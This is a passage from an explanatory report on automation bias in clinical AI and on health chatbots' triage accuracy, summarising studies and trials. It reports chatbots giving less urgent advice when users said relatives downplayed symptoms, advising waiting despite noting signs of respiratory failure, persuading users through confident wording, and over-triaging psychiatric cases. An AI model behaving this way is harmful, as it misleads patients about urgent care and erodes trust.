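The benefit also depended on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among the half of participants with a higher need for cognition, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people who benefited most also liked forcing less than the simpler designs.

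Later results are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people pause over the AI's advice only when their trust in it was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures failed particularly with people with little need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on false statements by LLMs in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

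Experts who decide before seeing an AI's advice may become too attached to their own answer. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, describes an experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's reading either with the X-ray or after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Research on earlier diagnostic software likewise suggests that advice improves doctors' accuracy if it comes before they form a hypothesis but does little afterwards. Deciding first therefore suits an AI whose mistakes a doctor would recognise, but is a poor choice if the AI is mainly useful for suggesting diagnoses that doctors overlook.

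### Explanations and the cost of checking

Seeing an AI's reasons for an answer might help people notice when those reasons are bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

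Everyone with AI assistance saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

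The average combined opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but for the beer reviews and test questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. This kind of explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer even when the answer is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign of the AI's competence instead of evaluating its content.

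Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by a person instead of the AI did not help significantly either.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit, and that most earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking easier. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have no new reason to check.

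They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path from start to exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could find the error by following the path. In the first study, with 340 people, the explanation reduced overreliance in large mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but not measurably in small or medium ones.

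The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People followed wrong advice more often with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the path, but checking them took more work.

This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but an AI's mistakes are unusually easy to check in a maze. A line that crosses a wall proves that the AI is wrong, whereas a mistaken diagnosis can come with plausible reasons and no visible contradiction. An explanation helps most if it refers to evidence the person can quickly inspect, such as an area of a scan or a line in the patient's record.

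*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to clinical practice. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one image. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's output as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning.

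The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with short answers (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with lists (3.2 to 16.3).

But the step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a short answer. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That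 analysis left out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

The warning about lists is stronger. Radiologists who saw a list followed its first diagnosis in 80.0% of cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This may seem surprising, because doctors routinely list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. A list the doctor writes may therefore work quite differently from one the AI supplies.

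### Signals of uncertainty

An AI can also show how likely its answer is to be wrong. For this to be useful, its confidence should be *calibrated*, which means that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Experiments with confidence displays have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a display of the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Written explanations and asking people to think about their own confidence had little effect. In the meal experiment, people who saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

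The strongest test with doctors is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the Pakistani group that had shown how planted errors mislead physicians. The researchers randomly assigned 72 doctors with training in AI to two groups. Both diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

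One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
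- **Orange:** the average was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

If ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 85% (average 95%) give an orange light, while ratings of 95%, 95% and 65% (average 85%) give a red one. A very low rating from a single model can therefore be enough to turn the light red.

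Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers marking the answers did not know which group each doctor was in. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small or quite large.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong recommendations. If the signals made no difference when the advice was right, the gain on the three flawed cases would be about 15 points. If they also made doctors doubt good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger, but doctors did worse on the others. Separate scores for the two kinds of case are needed to tell which happened. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same doctors saw both.

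#### When the signal is wrong

The signal can fail. The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 is from the same family as the model that gave the advice. A model may be good at spotting an error that a researcher has inserted into its answer but miss one it would make itself. If models from different companies learned the same mistake from similar training data, all three raters may confidently approve it.

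A green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light. Suppose that doctors normally correct 40% of an AI's errors. With the light, they correct 70% of the errors it flags but only 20% of those it doesn't, because they take the lack of a warning as reassurance. For every 100 errors, the results are:

| Errors the signal flags | Flagged errors corrected | Unflagged errors corrected | Total corrected |
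|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 30 |

With these invented figures, the light makes things worse if it flags fewer than 40% of the errors. Requiring unanimous certainty for green reduces the risk of false reassurance, but it turns more correct answers orange. If nearly every answer is orange, doctors may start ignoring the colour.

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange warns against using AI to check AI, arguing that doctors would be comparing hallucinations instead of catching them. He had seen models give the same confidence score for a patient in an unfamiliar context as for a textbook case. The Pakistani trial suggests that automated ratings can still be useful, but it tested them on errors that researchers had planted. A better test would use the advising model's own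 mistakes, including ones that the other models share.

### Training

Teaching people about automation bias does not reliably prevent it. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training and still did much worse with flawed advice. Medical expertise is not enough protection either. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine out of ten studies.

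The same review found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians who viewed AI more favourably were more likely to accept its recommendations. A course that teaches general distrust might therefore reduce overreliance, but it would probably make people reject good advice too. Doctors need to learn where a particular system tends to fail.

General lessons in avoiding bias have a poor record. In a controlled trial, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to use forcing strategies on their own and found that this did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Other researchers have criticised the methods of studies in this area, so neither the positive nor the negative results are very reliable. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that prompts at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching beforehand.

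Letting people see the system fail during training is more promising. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small, and it didn't follow people for months, so it doesn't show how often they would need to repeat the training.

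Medical schools are beginning to try similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and practiced on a web application containing a chatbot. According to the paper, research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

### Accountability

The best evidence that accountability helps comes from another flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. This is stronger than the earlier finding about pilots who happened to feel accountable, because the researchers decided who would be accountable for what.

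This is still weak evidence for a policy in hospitals or control rooms. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, and a similar instruction made no significant difference to Mosier's pilots. The wording of the duty probably matters too, because a doctor who must justify the final diagnosis has more reason to check the AI's advice than one who must justify only departures from it.

### Planted errors

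Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and employers can counter this by adding deliberate ones. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards tells the screeners whether they noticed them.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) provided the main experimental support. They had people search images for targets that seldom appeared and tried several ways to reduce the number they missed. The successful method was to interrupt the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again.

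The improvement came mostly from people becoming more willing to report a target, rather than better at spotting one. In the earlier model, this would tend to raise both *c* and *f*, so planted errors could also lead reviewers to overturn more correct outputs. The experiments tested visual search without AI advice, and people may not detect a subtle mistake in a treatment plan the way they detect a weapon in a bag.

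If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and an employer adds 40 cases with planted errors, reviewers have 4% more work, and the share of cases with errors rises from 1% to nearly 5%. The software must remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. The employer can also use the results to estimate how many errors the reviewers catch, but only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

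### Independent second readers

A second person helps only if they make a separate judgement. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as students flying alone. Raees and Papangelis cite an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues in which people used an AI to help predict whether offenders would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether or not it was right. People who discuss a recommendation they have all seen may reinforce each other's trust in it.

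The highest-risk scans in the MASAI trial still had a second reader, but the trial tested the AI procedure as a whole, so it doesn't show how much that reader contributed.

The benefit also depends on what happens when the readers disagree. Suppose that each reader corrects 40% of an AI's errors and overturns 1% of its right outputs, independently of the other. Two readers together would notice 64% of the errors. If either reader can overturn the AI, however, they also spoil about 2% of the right outputs:

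| Errors in 10,000 cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 500 | 100 |
| One reader | 395 | 159 |
| Two readers, either can overturn | 369 | 233 |

The second reader barely helps with the weaker AI and makes results worse with the better one. Treating a disagreement as a reason to look again, perhaps with a third person, would be better than letting one objection decide the result. A second reader is also more likely to be independent if they record their judgement before seeing the AI's output or the first reader's opinion.

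### Comparing the measures

If the AI misses a tumour, there may be no statement to explain or rate. Having people decide before they see the AI's advice, or read the case independently, can also reduce errors of omission, because they search the case without the AI's guidance.

The effects in this table come from different tasks, so they do not show which measure is strongest:

| Measure | Main evidence of an effect | Time cost | Errors it mainly reduces |
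|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first or waiting | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%, with no overall gain | A first decision, or 30 seconds per case | Commission; possibly omission if the person decides first |
| Explanations | Less overreliance in large mazes, none measurable in smaller ones | Reading and checking; less than solving the task if the design is good | Commission, if the person can check the reasons |
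| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Doctors scored 7.6 points higher | Probably seconds to read, plus closer checks of flagged cases | Commission, if the signal flags the error |
| Training that includes failures | More checking in an experiment with 24 people | Hours, probably with repeats | Commission |
| Accountability | Fewer errors among students in a flight simulator | Time for more checking and for reviewing decisions | Both |
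| Planted errors | Fewer missed targets in visual search without AI | 4% more cases in the example | Errors that reviewers overlook because they are rare |
| Independent second reader | Little direct evidence on AI advice; 64% of errors noticed instead of 40% in the example | Up to twice the reading time | Both |

Combining measures can also save time. A 30-second wait in each of 1,000 cases takes more than eight hours. If the AI is wrong in 50 of them and the wait has the same effect as in the meal experiment, people follow eight fewer wrong suggestions, or about one for every hour of waiting. If a traffic light flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, and only flagged cases have the wait, the waiting takes 68 minutes in total, or between 10 and 11 minutes for each wrong suggestion that people no longer follow. There would be no wait for the ten wrong answers that the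 light missed. Buçinca and colleagues proposed this kind of selective forcing, partly because users might tolerate an annoying feature if they rarely encountered it.

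## Asking a chatbot for advice and deciding what to do

Most of these measures need a hospital or a software designer to introduce them, so someone at home who asks a chatbot about a pain usually doesn't have them. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five of those conversations concerned personal symptoms or a condition. Questions about symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

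Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question notices something wrong, decides what to type, answers any follow-up questions, reads the reply, works out what it means and then acts. Choosing what to do is a form of *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *Under-triage* is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* is the opposite.

### A trial with 1,298 people

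*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial in which the two people got opposite advice about the same headache. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

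The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants imagined being the patient in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

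| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average | 56.3% on average |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2% | Not reported |
| Participants with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Participants without a chatbot | 47% | About 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial. The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition than any of the chatbot groups. The four groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, and all tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

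The table shows that the models could name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases but did so in only about 69% of conversations. Participants then named one in less than 35%, so more right answers were lost after the model had given them than before.

The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer. Some of the loss may also be due to how the researchers tested the models alone, because they asked directly for a list of conditions, while a participant might ask only what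 to do.

The second loss happened when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", and confident wording may well have persuaded others.

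The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a right answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

#### The headache messages

Two users sent GPT-4o messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages.

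Only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the first user had left out a decisive fact. But the symptoms in the first message can also mean meningitis, which a doctor would have wanted to rule out before recommending a dark room. The user's omission and the model's failure to ask about it both contributed to the bad advice.

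#### Acting the part of a patient

The participants were not ill. They worked from a written description of the symptoms and faced no danger if they chose badly. Real patients might leave out fewer details, because they are experiencing the symptoms themselves, or more, because they are frightened or in pain. The trial also covered mostly common conditions, which may have helped the control group, since ordinary web pages describe these well.

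### Why tests without people mislead

Developers commonly test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

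Exam questions skip the steps at which the trial's participants went wrong, which were describing the problem and interpreting the reply.

Simulated patients are supposed to fill this gap. The researchers repeated the trial with an LLM in place of each participant, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

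The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. Its results for the level of care only weakly predicted the human results, and its results for conditions did not predict them at all. A company that used simulated patients to find dangerous gaps in its chatbot could therefore fix the wrong ones. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior author Adam Mahdi calls for tests with diverse, real users and compares them to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass.

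#### Would newer models do better?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. More medical knowledge alone would not help much with naming conditions, because the old models already named them in 95% of cases when given all the facts. They had more room to improve at recommending the right level of care. A newer model could also help by asking better questions or giving clearer answers, but only a trial with users can measure that.

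Such trials are still rare. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared an LLM with ordinary internet search. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but no results appear to be public yet.

### The unformed complaint

People often contact a doctor before they know what their problem is. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call the distance between a vague complaint and a description a clinician can use the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study the paper cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

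Their opening example is the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", sent to ChatGPT in July 2026. The reply began with possible causes and common symptoms of food poisoning, then recommended small sips of fluid and foods such as toast and rice, and then listed reasons to seek urgent care. The model asked questions only at the end, including one about major medical conditions.

If the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, vomiting may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A patient who feels too ill to read past the advice about toast won't mention the diabetes, and the model's answer will have reinforced the patient's mistaken guess.

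#### An instruction to ask first

Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that opened with harmless-sounding or incomplete messages. The dangerous facts came out over later turns. Each model handled each case twice, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to do four things in order:

1. Ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case is.
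2. Say plainly if something the patient plans to do is unsafe.
3. Recommend a suitable level of care.
4. Write a short summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
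| Corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The only uncorrected plan came from a 60-year-old with stomach pain who typed "im foing to drink and sleep". The model's reply treated the drink as water and approved of small sips, but warned against sleeping the pain off.

The case that began with "chest hurt" was an exception, because all three models gave emergency warnings and asked questions even without the instruction. The problem was greatest when the first message sounded ordinary, as with a sore leg that turned out to be a possible blood clot.

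In these runs, the patient revealed the dangerous facts on schedule whether or not the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore reran two cases with a simulated patient who gave medical information only when asked. In the vomiting case, before the patient announced a skipped insulin dose, diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the leg case, the long car journey that raised the risk of a clot came up in all six runs. The instruction made the models ask before advising but did not ensure they asked the right question. A sore calf may point fairly directly to a clot, whereas vomiting has so many possible causes that a model can ask several sensible questions and miss the important one.

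The demonstration used four cases with one run per condition, too few to estimate how often chatbots make these mistakes. The researchers scored the conversations themselves, and their simulated patient may differ from a real one in the ways Bean's trial revealed. Giving some advice first is sometimes safe. Once the models had the dangerous facts, they recognised the danger and usually recommended suitable care.

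#### Larger tests of asking

Hua and colleagues' *CARE-BENCH* covers many more cases. The researchers reconstructed its 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources and divided them into stages. At each stage, the model receives what the patient has disclosed so far, and its reply counts as one of four actions: asking for information, recommending self-care, recommending non-urgent care or recommending urgent care.

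The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time. The instruction didn't tell them to ask first, which may explain why they asked much less often than in the smaller experiment. Telling a model to be safe may make it recommend care sooner. The score may also understate how often the models asked questions, because another LLM assigned a single action to each reply, and many replies mix questions with recommendations.

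Evidence from real users also favours having the chatbot ask questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user decide what to mention, while the other four drew out more information, for example with a fixed set of questions or a minimum number of turns. Those four diagnosed more accurately, but a better diagnosis helps only if the user understands it and acts on it.

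### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes as the first independent one. They wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then made 16 versions of each case by varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance. They tested the chatbot on all 960 versions.

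ChatGPT Health did well in textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it under-triaged 52% of the cases that physicians classed as clear emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases that patients could manage at home, according to figures that Hua and colleagues cite in *CARE-BENCH*.

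In borderline cases, the chatbot's advice changed much more often when the user said that family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes made the advice less urgent. The chatbot also showed alerts about a suicide helpline more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to harm themselves.

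#### Four cases behind the percentage

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, looked more closely at the 52%. It comes from only four of the 60 cases, because the others were less urgent or had a range of acceptable answers. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis. For each condition, one case included measurements and the other gave only symptoms and history. Each case had 16 variants, making 64 tests, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them.

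Those 33 under-triaged results came from 28 of the 32 asthma tests (88%) and five of the 32 diabetes tests (16%). The 52% average does not describe either illness well, and it is weak evidence about emergencies outside the four cases.

The original test also required the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. To see how much the format mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six models in four formats:

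| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the exam-style instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

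With the same patient-style message, measured under-triage was 50.0% when the models answered freely and 20.8% when they chose a letter. An earlier experiment by the same group found the opposite effect in an asthma case of its own. Three of five models chose the emergency letter in at most 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time in free text. The group first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but withdrew that general claim after the later, larger experiment.

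Scoring explains part of the difference. In free text, the models typically told a patient with signs of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. Two of the six models also served as judges and converted each free-text answer into one letter. They often chose "within 24–48 hours" because they were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe.

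Advice of this kind depends on the patient following all of it. Someone who reads "get seen today" but misses the part about when to go to the emergency department may arrive too late. Bean's participants often failed to identify the right medical condition even when it came up in the conversation, so a doctor's judgement that a reply is safe doesn't show that a patient will use it safely.

#### What survives of each study

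Ramaswamy and colleagues still have good evidence that ChatGPT Health, as they tested it, often chose less urgent care for asthma than their physicians did. It is less certain that the physicians were right, because the reviewer in the second study thought another label besides emergency was also defensible. The finding about relatives who play down symptoms is more certain, since it compares answers to the same cases in the same format. The critique does not affect the finding about suicide alerts. The 52% figure does not estimate what share of emergencies the chatbot misses in everyday use.

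Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the format can change a triage score a lot, in either direction. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they could not test the product itself and ran only one of the 16 variants of each case. Their experiment also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it, since the model wrote a new answer for each format. They think the most important test still missing is one in which the model can ask questions and get scripted answers.

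### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric triage depends even more on what a person says, because there is often no relevant blood test or temperature reading. Some patients don't recognise that they are ill, so a person in a manic episode may ask a chatbot for help with a grand business plan without mentioning their mental health.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 written cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency. The cases included suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. For each case, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message and had to choose the level of urgency.

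The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often identified that the person was getting much worse or could not keep themselves safe, but cited the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence as a reason for less urgency. They also reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so a warning triggered by low stated confidence would have caught none of them.

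Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among four options. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more often. Unnecessary referrals take appointments that other patients need, and they may reduce trust in the same way false alarms do.

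The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a fairly similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Developers might therefore reduce over-triage by adjusting those lines. When Weilnhammer and colleagues did this for each chatbot and applied the new lines to differently worded messages about the same cases, accuracy rose without more missed emergencies, though new cases would be a harder test. The right level is also partly a matter of judgement, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed about 63% of the time.

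The 5.5% miss rate is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the two tests involved different illnesses, products and instructions. The psychiatric messages were also unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words. A distressed person may write only one sentence, and the test did not show whether the chatbots would ask for more detail. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings and makes a competing health chatbot that was not in the test.

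### Reading the answer and acting on it

A reply can contain the right advice and still leave the reader unsure what to do. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who told ChatGPT, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply recommended lying down and sipping water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, went through common causes and finally asked whether the user could walk steadily. Answering that question was the most useful next step, but a dizzy person might never have read that far.

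Patients may also be unable to tell a good answer from a poor one. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots, whereas the laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians judged more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. If that holds more widely, a more thorough answer could be less useful to a patient.

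Researchers know least about what people do after a chatbot gives them advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing self-care. In experiments, people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. But this research mostly recorded what people intended to do, and intentions are a weak guide to whether someone with chest pain will call an ambulance.

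### Where chatbots have helped

Results are more encouraging for chatbots that prepare people for an appointment. These patients have already decided to see a doctor, so a poor answer is less likely to keep them at home, and the doctor can correct it.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) with 100 patients of a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarised their answers and invited corrections before suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the conversation and a summary.

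A physician watched each conversation live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, and none had to be stopped. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The supervising physicians spoke to patients on three occasions, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks after the visits, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who attended. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source of each list rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses as similar in quality, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors' opinions were not independent of AMIE's, because many of them had read its summary before the visit.

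The clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. The study also had no comparison group. It therefore supports using AMIE to take patients' histories under supervision before a visit, but doesn't show whether AMIE could safely advise someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared two chatbots by analysing conversations with 802 American adults who were using Google's health app. Some talked to a chatbot given minimal instructions. The others used one that asked for background, explained what to expect at the visit and helped them choose questions for the doctor. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

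| | Structured chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users who felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Users confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated as comprehensive throughout | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated as medically safe throughout | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The difference in safety could be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Both groups' chatbots used the same underlying model, so the gains came from how the designers structured the conversation. The study does not show that preparing with either chatbot is better than preparing without one.

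Users' opinions were not a reliable sign of quality, since their ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians'. Similarly, in Bean's trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, even though they had chosen the right care no more often.

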